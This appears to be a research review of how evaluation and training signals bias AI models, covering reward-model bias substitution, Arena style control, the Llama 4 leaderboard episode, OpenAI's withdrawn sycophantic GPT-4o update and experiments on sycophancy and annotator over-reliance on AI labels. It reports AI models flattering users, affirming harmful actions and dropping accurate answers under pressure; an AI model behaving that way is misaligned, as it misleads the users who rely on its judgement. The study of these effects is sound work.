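Reducing a model's preference for one feature can also strengthen its preference for another. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a correction of this kind, a penalty on long answers, when training a small Llama model. They repeated the training four times at each strength of penalty. The strongest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

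Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. Training a model to be brief could lead it to drop hedges because they add words and because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. The experiment does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning.

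Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this test cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature, because a language model trained with the reward model comes to write answers unlike those in the set. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing these biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of those answers. These measurements can still miss a bias that has moved to a feature nobody measured.

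## Public votes on chatbots and rankings corrected for style and tone

Public rankings of chatbots can reflect the same preferences as reward models. If voters favour long or cheerful answers, models that write them will rank higher even when the content is no better. The research group LMSYS started the best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena, which later became a company called LMArena, since renamed Arena. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. Its operators have tried to measure how length, formatting and tone affect the votes, and to subtract these effects from the scores.

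### From votes to scores

Visitors to Arena vote between answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names straight after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. Voters therefore can't reward a famous company unless they get a model to identify itself. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an AI classifier that looks for requests such as "What is your name?" so that the operators can discard those conversations. They made up less than 4% of votes in July 2025. The operators also remove surplus copies of very common requests, as well as votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

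Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the remaining votes to give each model a score based on how often it won and how strong its opponents were. It rescales these scores to look like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

The leading models now have very similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, reports that in the first week of September Claude Fable 5 had 1507 points (±5), Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 (±4), and all of the top ten had at least 1492. On the chess scale, a lead of 15 points means winning only 52% of votes, so even a slight preference shared by voters for one model's style could change the order.

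### Subtracting length and formatting

In August 2024, the operators wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude lower than its reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. For every vote, a program measures four features of each answer: its length in tokens, and the number of headings, list elements and pieces of bold text. It then calculates the relative difference in each feature,

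(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B).

An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, and the relative difference is only 0.02. Between 40 tokens and 20 it is 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. The program puts the four differences on a common scale and adds them to the formula for the votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(*m*A − *m*B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄).

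Here *m*A and *m*B are the strengths of the two models, each *z* is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each *γ* is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. It can separate them because the same two models' answers differ more in length on some requests than on others. If a model beats the same opponent more often when its answer is relatively long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

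The style-controlled score, based on *m*, predicts how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and amount of formatting.

The table shows the weights LMSYS found when it controlled for all four features, for formatting alone and for length alone.

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
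| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Assuming the units are standard deviations, as is usual, when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins about 56% of votes, and an answer with one standard deviation more list elements wins about 51%.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, and its answers are always one unit longer. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, or 54% of votes. On the chess scale, its lead falls from about 70 points to 27. If voters still liked length as much as they did in 2024, answers a third of a unit longer would add about 14 points, roughly the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

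Some models moved a long way when LMSYS applied the correction. It also published a separate ranking for difficult requests.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
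| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate, so four of these started in sixth place. LMSYS announced that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but in its own figures the model kept the same overall rank and rose one place on hard requests. The drops for the two small models are much clearer.

### Whether a cheerful tone wins votes

Length and formatting relate more to ease of processing than to feeling. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone by adding the number of emoji and five categories of tone to the regression. This is probably the most direct large-scale measurement of how emotion affects ratings of AI. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified the tone of each chatbot's replies from "very negative" to "very positive", with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how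 cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

| Feature | Weight with length and formatting included | Weight without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headings | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

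Positive tone was associated with winning, and neutral or mildly negative tone with losing. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Adding length and formatting to the regression reduced the weight for a very positive tone by about a third, so part of that tone's apparent advantage came from very positive answers being longer or more heavily formatted. The weights for tone are hard to convert into votes because the size of a unit probably depends on how common each tone is.

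After the correction for style and tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose.

LMArena also published simple win rates, which suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures do not adjust for which model wrote the answer. Recent models tend to be better, and LMArena had noticed that they were also more expressive than earlier ones, so a cheerful answer may have won because a stronger model wrote it.

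Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which seems at odds with a simple preference for pleasant answers. Arena suggests that some users ask for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me", and vote for a model that obliges. The category may also include blunt corrections. Arena's example tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. Its example of a negative answer is dismissive about the wording of a puzzle, but also wrongly says that a girl has seven sisters when she has one, so a voter could mark it down for the error rather than the tone.

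The regression measures the tone of the text, not how voters felt. For example, a grieving user may find an enthusiastic answer unpleasant. If self-validation theory is right, a warm tone could also help good answers and hurt bad ones, and this difference would not show up in the average effect. The results are consistent with a small validation bias but can't establish one.

### The Llama 4 episode

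A developer can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but voters on LMArena had judged a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said that Meta should have made that clearer and that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to rank the version that Meta had released, and changed its rules for developers.

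The experimental version of Llama was popular with voters. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the rankings, includes an example that applies the basic formula, without style control, to votes released in July 2025. The experimental version came ninth, 57 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The main problem was that one model's score appeared to belong to another, and style control could not have fixed that. The episode still shows how a developer can move a model up a ranking by making it more appealing without making it more capable.

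Developers can benefit from voters' tastes without tuning a model for votes, by submitting several versions under code names and releasing the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised undisclosed private testing of this kind and the selective reporting of scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 5 points, luck alone will make the best-scoring one appear about 4 points better than it is. If the versions differ in style, the winner will also tend to have the style voters like most.

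LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the paper's factual claims, including its figure of 8.8% for the share of open models on the leaderboard, which LMArena put at 40.9%. LMArena discloses in its FAQ that codenamed models are often unreleased versions. Since September 2025, it has labelled the score of a model tested before release "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after release. These later votes correct for luck in the early score, but not for voters' continuing preference for a model's style.

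### What style control removes

Style control removes the whole association between a feature and the votes, whether or not the association is a bias. Suppose that *β* is the undeserved advantage an answer gets from one extra unit of length, and *κ* is how much better longer answers really are, on average, per unit. The regression estimates only the sum,

*γ* = *β* + *κ*.

If 0.10 of the 0.25 is bias and 0.15 reflects useful content, a model whose answers are one unit longer should lose about 17 points, but style control subtracts 43. If models instead ramble when they don't know the answer, *κ* is negative and the correction is too small.

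LMSYS acknowledged from the start that the regression can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its quality. For example, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

The published weights show that a regression can attribute one feature's effect to another. The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression included length, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from length or something that goes with it. The weight for length might also shrink if the regression included how much useful information each answer contained.

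In Arena's regression, length has by far the largest weight and lists have very little, whereas people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment usually chose lists and rejected padding. That experiment used a few judges and artificial rewrites, so it doesn't show how Arena's voters would choose. Still, the contrast is another sign that the weight for length partly reflects useful detail.

A correction that Arena introduced in May 2026 is easier to defend. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. It added a term for this to the regression, as it does for length. Being on the left cannot make an answer more accurate or useful, so subtracting that advantage removes only bias. Voters also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and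 the same update corrected for this. That correction is less clearly justified, because an answer that continues smoothly from the earlier ones may be better.

Style control also does not correct for features it does not measure. The four original features do not include confidence, flattery or technical vocabulary, and a confident answer need not be longer or have more headings. Developers who know that length no longer improves a model's score may look for other ways to please voters, much as the language model's answers became more confident when Lamparth and colleagues penalised their length.

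One set of style weights may not suit every use. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

### Should style count as quality?

In a July 2026 post, Arena argued that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well. It worried more that an attractive answer could hide errors.

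This position is reasonable if the ranking is meant to show which answers people find most useful. A heading can help someone find the right step in a set of instructions, so correcting for it would make such a ranking worse. If the ranking is meant to show which models know and reason best, the same heading is mostly a distraction.

Arena now looks for factual errors directly instead of treating style as a sign of them. It takes a random sample of comparisons, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. Arena then calculates a combined ranking that gives these results a weight of 25% and people's votes 75%.

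By July 2026, the agents had checked more than 1.3 million claims from text conversations and estimated that 87% were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual. As the ranking gave more weight to factual accuracy, OpenAI's models and Grok rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. If voters miss many errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, that would explain the weak relationship between preference and accuracy. But the relationship does not prove that voters were misled, because some may have noticed a small error and still found the answer more useful.

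The factual score can favour answers that make few claims. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checks are "very pedantic" and that a detailed answer that is 90% true can lose to one that makes very few claims, all of them true. For this reason, the votes keep most of the weight. The checks also would not have changed the result in the credit card example from the first section, because both answers were accurate.

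As of late 2026, the combined ranking is optional, and the default text ranking appears to use people's votes with style control. Arena made an exception for search in 2025, which implies that the correction was already standard for ordinary chat. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but has no separate version corrected for sentiment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also includes a form of style control.

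According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company introduced a ranking in July 2026 in which reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences score the answers. If voters favour long or cheerful answers, that preference can therefore affect the scores of answers that no voter has read.

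## Answers that agree with the user: the withdrawn GPT-4o update and later experiments

Chatbot companies also learn what people like from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users ask about their own plans, essays and quarrels, so an answer that takes their side may please them more than it would please a paid annotator. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it had become too sycophantic.

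### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days earlier, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The later account describes the training in more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model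 used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 more total reward than a flattering one. One change cuts this lead by 0.4 and another by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training then makes flattery more common.

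It is unclear how much of the problem came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a test in which the company removed the new signal and kept the other changes. The first account describes such feedback as a normal part of training, so the update may have increased its influence rather than introduced it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

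### Why the update passed its tests

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test questions, checks its safety and has experienced staff talk to it. It then runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who have the old version. The test relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model.

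The A/B test for the April update suggested that users liked it. But the test measured almost the same thing as the new reward, users' immediate approval, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on it whether or not its advice has improved. The update also did well on the fixed test questions, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it later said that releasing the update was "the wrong call". The model itself caused the testers' unease, which carried information that was absent from the measurements.

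By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce sycophancy. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B test results are good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. In its earlier account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose between several default personalities.

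### How approval becomes a training signal

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a plan to leave their job and open a café. The chatbot could call the plan brave and well thought out, or it could point out that the budget omits rent. The praise is more pleasant to read, so the user is more likely to give it a thumbs-up. Training on many such ratings makes the next version of the model affirm its users more often. This pleases more users, who then give the new version better feedback.

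The pleasure in this example is an integral feeling because the answer causes it. The effects of users' moods mostly average out over millions of clicks, but the advantage of affirming answers does not.

OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, but it did not measure how users felt. The explanation that users favour these answers because agreement is pleasant is therefore an inference, and later experiments test parts of it.

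### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, in versions available by August 2025.

Human advisers on Reddit and in newspaper columns affirmed the person's actions in 39% of 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models did so in about 87% on average, which is 48 percentage points more and over twice the human rate. Cheng and colleagues incorrectly describe this difference as "48% higher" in the published paper. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the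 models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The models also affirmed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest actions.

On the forum posts, the models had to choose one of two verdicts. The percentages for advice requests and harmful actions leave out neutral and implicitly affirming answers, which made up the majority. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for the advice requests. When all answers are included, people explicitly affirmed the user in about 12% of cases and the models in about 25%. People explicitly disapproved in 19% of cases and no model did so in more than about 7%, so the models differed from people as much in how rarely they disapproved as in how often they approved.

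Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend or counsellor. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, the researchers accept that any single human comparison is imperfect, because people expect a chatbot to be an adviser, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They add that their results were similar when they used online crowdworkers' judgements instead.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts whose authors the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that affirmed or criticised the author's behaviour. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

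In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both sets of instructions also told it to be polite and empathetic.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were, in points on roughly seven-point scales, when the reply affirmed the user.

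| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right the user was | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
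| Likelihood of asking again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

People who read an affirming reply felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, yet they rated the reply more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. One possible explanation, from self-validation theory, is that a pleasant reply makes people more confident in a view they already hold.

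Participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. They also did not seem to recognise the affirming model as biased. About 7% of those who talked to it spontaneously described it as objective or fair, compared with 8% for the critical model. One reason may be that the models often affirm people in neutral, academic language. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

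An important weakness of the comparison is that one reply approved of the user and the other condemned them, so the gap in ratings could come from pleasure at the approval, displeasure at the criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval. In the live chats, the critical model also had to find fault with everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, so it may have deserved some of its low ratings.

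### Models trained to sound warm

A model can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. They compared each trained model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

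On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's summary reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user said they were sad, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap did not change reliably when the user was angry or happy, and it shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Both kinds of model made more errors when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. On these messages, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

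To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. The warm and cold styles may still have differed in more than warmth, and commercial developers use more elaborate training than the study did.

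No user rated the answers during this training, so the extra errors did not come from anyone approving false statements. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, or that earlier training had rewarded warmth over correctness. In either case, training a model on annotators' choices might make it warmer but less accurate, even if the annotators were always choosing the warmer of two equally accurate answers.

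### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without special instructions and with three different sets of instructions. One set told it to put accuracy before agreement, another to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the third to agree even at the expense of the facts. The table omits the supportive version, whose results mostly fell between those of the ordinary and most sycophantic versions.

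| Test | Told to be accurate | No instructions | Told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's view on questions about language research | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Validates the user in social situations | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing of those situations | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Answers correctly after the user argues for a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
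| Answers correctly without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

The questions about language research had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time. The last two rows use different sets of questions, so they can't be compared. The instructions hardly affected how many questions the model could answer, but they greatly affected whether it stood by an answer under pressure.

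A model might also change its answer for reasons other than pressure, such as answering at random when unsure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore compares each conversation with a copy that differs only in the user's line. It covers eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-6 Astra.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the broadest comparison, sending 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. The models favoured the user's side, but newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The test used only each model's first reply, so it did not measure whether models give way after repeated objections.

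These results suggest that sycophancy existed before the withdrawn update and continued after it. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update, and it affirmed users in 91% of the advice cases where it took a clear position. GPT-5 did so equally often.

### Whether more agreement always wins more approval

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people prefer agreeable answers only up to a point. If they always preferred the most agreeable answer, developers who followed user feedback would keep making their models more sycophantic.

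Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss public policy, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-focused version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, although it had been instructed to be respectful. They did not rate either sycophantic version reliably higher than the ordinary one. Another 198 people used the versions to improve an email, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

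In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they had no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

The experiment also allows a comparison with using no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because even one-sided advice contained useful information. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push those people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence, but it did not leave people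 further apart than they were without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice, so their experiments can't show whether someone who asks a sycophantic chatbot about a quarrel ends up worse off than someone who asks nobody.

The limit may be different for personal conversations. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

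### Pleasure, prior belief or real comfort

People could rate affirming answers highly for at least three reasons. They may give a higher rating because they enjoy being affirmed, which would be validation bias. Confirmation bias may also make an answer seem more accurate because it matches what they already believe. Or the answer may help by comforting someone who is upset. A high rating is then partly correct if raters were asked how helpful the answer was.

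The people who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than others to say that it "understood me best", but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This fits a choice based on pleasure or comfort better than one based on a belief that the advice was correct, though people do not always know why they prefer something. But Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust, which fits the explanation based on prior belief.

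In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmation raised quality ratings by 0.46 points among people discussing their own conflicts and by 0.64 and 0.90 points among people imagining someone else's conflict. If comfort were the main reason, the effect should have been largest for people discussing their own conflicts. The results therefore count against comfort, and to some extent against pleasure, but the imagined conflicts also came with a more direct verdict, which may explain the difference.

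Tone may matter as well as the verdict. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants rated the quality of an affirming reply an estimated 0.64 points higher than that of a critical one when both sounded machine-like, but only about 0.2 points higher when both sounded like a close friend. The affirming reply's advantage in moral trust disappeared with the friend-like tone. People may therefore accept criticism fairly well if it is kind. However, the drop in the quality advantage was not statistically reliable, so a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

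Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, and recommended that future studies examine accuracy, agreement and style in the same conversation. One suitable design would use questions with known answers and record what participants believe before they read a reply. Half the participants would read a reply that agrees with them and half would read a reply that disagrees, with the same number of correct replies in each group. Within each group, half of the replies would include a compliment on something irrelevant, such as how clearly the participant writes. The compliment would make the reply more pleasant without making it agree more.

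Participants would rate accuracy and comfort separately, and a stranger with the same belief would rate the same reply. The researchers would contact the participants again some weeks later. The three explanations predict different results.

| Measurement | Pleasure | Prior belief | Real comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the compliment on rated accuracy | Raises it | None | None |
| Effect of agreement on the stranger's accuracy rating | Smaller than for the participant | As large as for the participant | None |
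| Participant's wellbeing some weeks later | No lasting change | No lasting change | Better after a comforting reply |

More than one explanation could be right, and the design would show how much each contributes. It would need emotional questions as well as factual ones, because few people need comforting about simple facts. Thumbs-up clicks can't distinguish between the explanations, because users give the same click whether they felt flattered, felt vindicated or received real help.

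## Checking labels that a machine proposes: effort, mood and the remedies tried

Unlike a thumbs-up rating, many labels have a correct answer, so an annotator's feelings should influence them less. However, many annotators now check labels that a model has proposed, a practice called pre-annotation. This can reduce weeks of work to days, but the annotator sees a possible answer, sometimes a wrong one, before forming a view.

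### An experiment with emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check such proposals. They paid 2,784 American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scopes separate a company's own emissions from those of its electricity and its suppliers.) The worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the proposals themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make with such tables.

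Each worker checked ten tables. The first three proposals were either all correct or all wrong, which tested whether a first impression of the AI would last. The remaining seven counted towards the results, and four of them were wrong. Some workers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a proposal, while others only had to reject it. Some workers could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay if they were among the most accurate 10%.

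Workers who had to type corrections rejected fewer proposals, whether the proposed figure was wrong or right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the workers' characteristics. Neither the first three proposals nor the bonus had a detectable effect.

Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but the effect on a real dataset depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that requiring corrections in the experiment raised the share of errors that workers missed by 3 percentage points but left overall accuracy unchanged. The experiment had four wrong proposals for every three right ones, so the share of right proposals that workers rejected would have fallen by 4 points. In a project with 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, the same shifts would mean 3 more missed errors but 36 fewer needless corrections. Having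 to find the correct value may have led some workers to discover that the proposed one was right.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful, though. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors in pre-annotated data were more systematic than the errors people make when working alone. When an annotator misses an error, the model's mistake stays in the data, and a new model trained on that data can learn it. Checking whether annotators agree doesn't reveal the problem, because they may all have accepted the same wrong proposal.

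Among the roughly 1,200 workers who had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate. The researchers call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but the high error rate also gave sceptics an advantage. Rejecting an extra 5% of proposals, right and wrong alike, raises accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points when four in seven are wrong, but lowers it by 4 points when one in ten is wrong. A developer who recruited sceptics to check an accurate model's proposals might therefore get worse labels.

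Lack of knowledge seems to have mattered more than any of the factors the researchers varied. Workers caught 82% of errors where the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the rules to spot. In one table, the proposed figure was right for a reason few people outside carbon accounting would know, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

### Why accepting a label is easy

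Accepting a proposed figure takes one click, while rejecting it properly means searching the table, applying the rules and perhaps typing a new value. An annotator may therefore save work by accepting a figure they doubt. This changes what the annotator reports but not what they believe, so it isn't a processing bias. Survey researchers see the same behaviour in respondents who learn that a "yes" leads to further questions and start answering "no".

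A proposal can also change what the annotator believes. Someone who has just read "533" will quickly spot 533 in the table, and may take the ease of finding it as a sign that it is the right figure, which would be a processing bias. Workers caught 77% of errors when the proposed number appeared in the table under another year or scope, and 82% when it was garbled and appeared nowhere in the table. This difference fits a processing bias, but a number that isn't in the table is also easier to rule out.

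People may also accept a proposed figure because they trust the machine. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias, and it could lead someone to accept a figure that was neither easy to find nor tedious to correct. Requiring people to type corrections changed how much work it took to reject a figure but not how easy the figure was to read, so Beck and colleagues tested effort, not fluency. They also had no group that worked without proposals, so they could not measure how many errors the proposals caused.

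One of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) included a group that worked without AI labels. Participants imagined that they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative, depending on whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Other participants saw an AI's label above each picture, which was always wrong for samples with 60% dark cells and right for the rest. Those who saw the labels with no warning about errors misclassified 35% of the samples with 60% dark cells, compared with only 4% for those who worked without labels.

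Both answers took one click, so the work of correcting a label can't explain the difference. Participants may have looked less carefully because an answer was already there, or they may have trusted the AI more than their own judgement. The AI's labels helped when they were right. On samples with 40% dark cells, which were about as hard to classify, people who saw the labels made errors 3% of the time, compared with 13% for people who didn't.

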